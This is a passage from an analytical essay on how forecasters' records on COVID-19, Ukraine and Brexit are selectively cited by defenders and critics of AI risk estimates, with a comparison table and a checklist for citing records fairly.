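Both sides had something to gain: Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and one member of Arb's team belonged to Samotsvety, a rival forecasting group. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded Arb's review and had also hired Good Judgment to expand its public COVID-19 forecasts, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

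Some writers concerned about AI risk avoided or corrected the inflated version. In 2019 Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, correctly described the result as the project's lead over a market. Alexander had repeated the claim about CIA analysts in 2020, but when Arb corrected it, he publicised the correction within days in Astral Codex Ten. He also reasonably argued in forecasters' favour that hardly anyone pools experts' opinions carefully in practice, so the real choice is often between a pooled forecast and one expert on the news.

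### What each text cites and leaves out

The next table covers texts from both sides of the dispute and from the platforms. It includes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* and *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 forum post by a former top-ranked trader on Manifold.

| Text | Record it cites | Record it leaves out | Writer's interest |
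|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex, 2020 | 3% on COVID-19, 23% on Brexit, 29% on Trump | The panel's early February range | None stated |
| Metaculus on Ukraine, 2022 | Its rise from 35% to 89% | The dip to about 45%, and the 8% for Kyiv | Promoting its own site |
| Hickman, 2024 | Metaculus on Ukraine | Every forecast about Kyiv, and COVID-19 | Metaculus employee |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2024 | Samotsvety's calibration, and unnamed studies | Every individual hit or miss | Has given a grant to a forecasting tool's creator |
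| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | The 2022 tournament's risk estimates | Every individual hit or miss | Oppose restrictions on AI development |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | All 38 resolved questions | – | Depends on grants for forecasting research |
| *Forecasting is way overrated*, 2026 | None | Every scored forecast | Says he would gain status if forecasting were useful |

Omitting forecasting failures isn't always misleading. Alexander's 2024 essay is about what probabilities mean, and its argument doesn't depend on how the Brexit forecast turned out. But someone who read only that essay wouldn't learn that Alexander had publicised three of forecasters' most famous low probabilities in a single 2020 post. That post is enough to show that defenders of AI risk estimates don't always hide the failures.

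The charge fits the accounts of Ukraine better. Metaculus calls its crowd's forecast "steadily increasing", although it dipped after reaching 52% on 18 January. Hickman gives 34% for 15 December, 45% for 28 January and 70% after an overnight jump on 11 February, but omits the 52%. The figures in each account only rise, so neither shows the dip. Hickman also compares the crowd's forecast with headlines such as Al Jazeera's "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". That comparison easily favours the crowd, because anyone choosing headlines afterwards can pick the worst one.

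*Predicting a global catastrophe* treats the Ukraine forecasts as a model for spotting a catastrophe in advance. But the post also describes a man with an excellent Metaculus record, a deep knowledge of Russian politics and a home in Russia, who was confidently wrong about the invasion until the day before it.

Platforms often promote themselves by citing how many forecasts they have collected rather than how accurate those were. In Scientific American's *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, two of Metaculus' founders and a consultant, who disclosed their connection, called its record "remarkably good" and reported 18,000 predictions about the pandemic, but gave no early forecast to support the claim. *900 forecasters on whether russia will invade ukraine*, which promoted Metaculus before the invasion, likewise mentions thousands of predictions since 2015. But it also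 drew attention to a forecast before the outcome was known, which could have embarrassed the company if the forecast had been wrong.

Some forecasting organisations have publicised their own failures and limits. The founder of Insight Prediction apologised for its market on the invasion of Ukraine, which stood at 78% on the eve, and wrote of Metaculus' forecasters, "They were right and we were wrong" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, admits in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that the company's forecasts add little when there isn't much public information. Even though the Forecasting Research Institute exists to make forecasts useful for questions like AI risk, it reported that short-term accuracy provides "limited evidence" about whose long-term risk estimates are most credible.

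The argument over the 2026 forum post was mostly about money. Its writer estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, with little result. The institute's chief executive replied that forecasts had informed AI companies and government agencies, but that most of the details were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim. He also volunteered that most forecasters seemed to be substantially underestimating AI progress.

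A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* defended prediction markets by saying that many prominent media outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning in 2016. Of the nine final forecasts compared earlier, only HuffPost's and the Princeton Election Consortium's were that confident. The commenter credited markets for the more reasonable odds published since then, but did not mention that markets gave Clinton between 78% and 89% in 2016, while FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model gave her 71%.

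### Do critics choose their failures as selectively?

Narayanan and Kapoor cite no forecasting failures. The famous ones would have been awkward for their argument, because they suspect that AI risk estimates are too high, whereas the 3% on COVID-19 and the 6% on Kabul were low probabilities for disasters that happened. The 3% was an error in the wrong direction to justify dismissing a high estimate of AI risk. It doesn't show that AI risk estimates are too low either, because that argument judges forecasters only on disasters that occurred.

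The critics cite the record selectively when they compare forecasters with domain experts. They say that if one has to trust any of the tournament's estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because "domain experts perform worse than forecasting experts". Arb had found two years earlier that very few studies compare the two groups, and that in the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The critics thus repeated a flattering account of forecasters and used it to favour the lower estimate.

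They also missed a finding that would have helped their case. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which introduced the tournament's results, reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Skill at predicting others' forecasts tends to go with accuracy, so this is weak evidence that better forecasters see less risk. It is weak because people whose own estimates are typical may find it easier to guess what others will say. The later scoring of 38 questions found no link between accuracy and lower risk estimates.

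Critics outside the AI dispute have been more selective about which failures they cite. The Winton Centre drew its lesson from one forecast, and Western Independent's attack on superforecasters focused on Brexit.

### A checklist for citing a record

1. Give the probability, its date and exactly what the question asked.
2. Say who made the forecast and how their answers were combined.
3. Compare it with a rival forecast of the same event on the same date.
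4. Explain how you chose the example, and mention the best-known one that points the other way.
5. Say how far the record resembles the forecast you want people to trust.
6. Disclose any interest.

Alexander writes of Samotsvety's forecasts, "Things that they assign 17% probability to will happen about 17% of the time." He names the forecasters but gives no dates, number of questions or rival for comparison. By the method used earlier for events given 3%, it would take about 1,000 independent questions to tell a true frequency of 17% from one of 20%. A study that pools forecasts of all probabilities can test calibration more easily, but Alexander doesn't name one. Good calibration on impeachments is also weak evidence of good calibration on extinction. It would be fairer to say that Samotsvety won the Foretell forecasting contest with a relative score about twice as good as the next team's,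 but that nobody has tested it on risks like human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's sentence about domain experts fails on the second and third points, because they don't say which experts they mean, how the experts' forecasts were pooled or how large the difference was. They also apply a general finding to AI without evidence that it holds there. They could have written, "In the only study we know of that pooled both groups, forecasters did about 3% better than health experts, and we don't know whether the same is true of AI."
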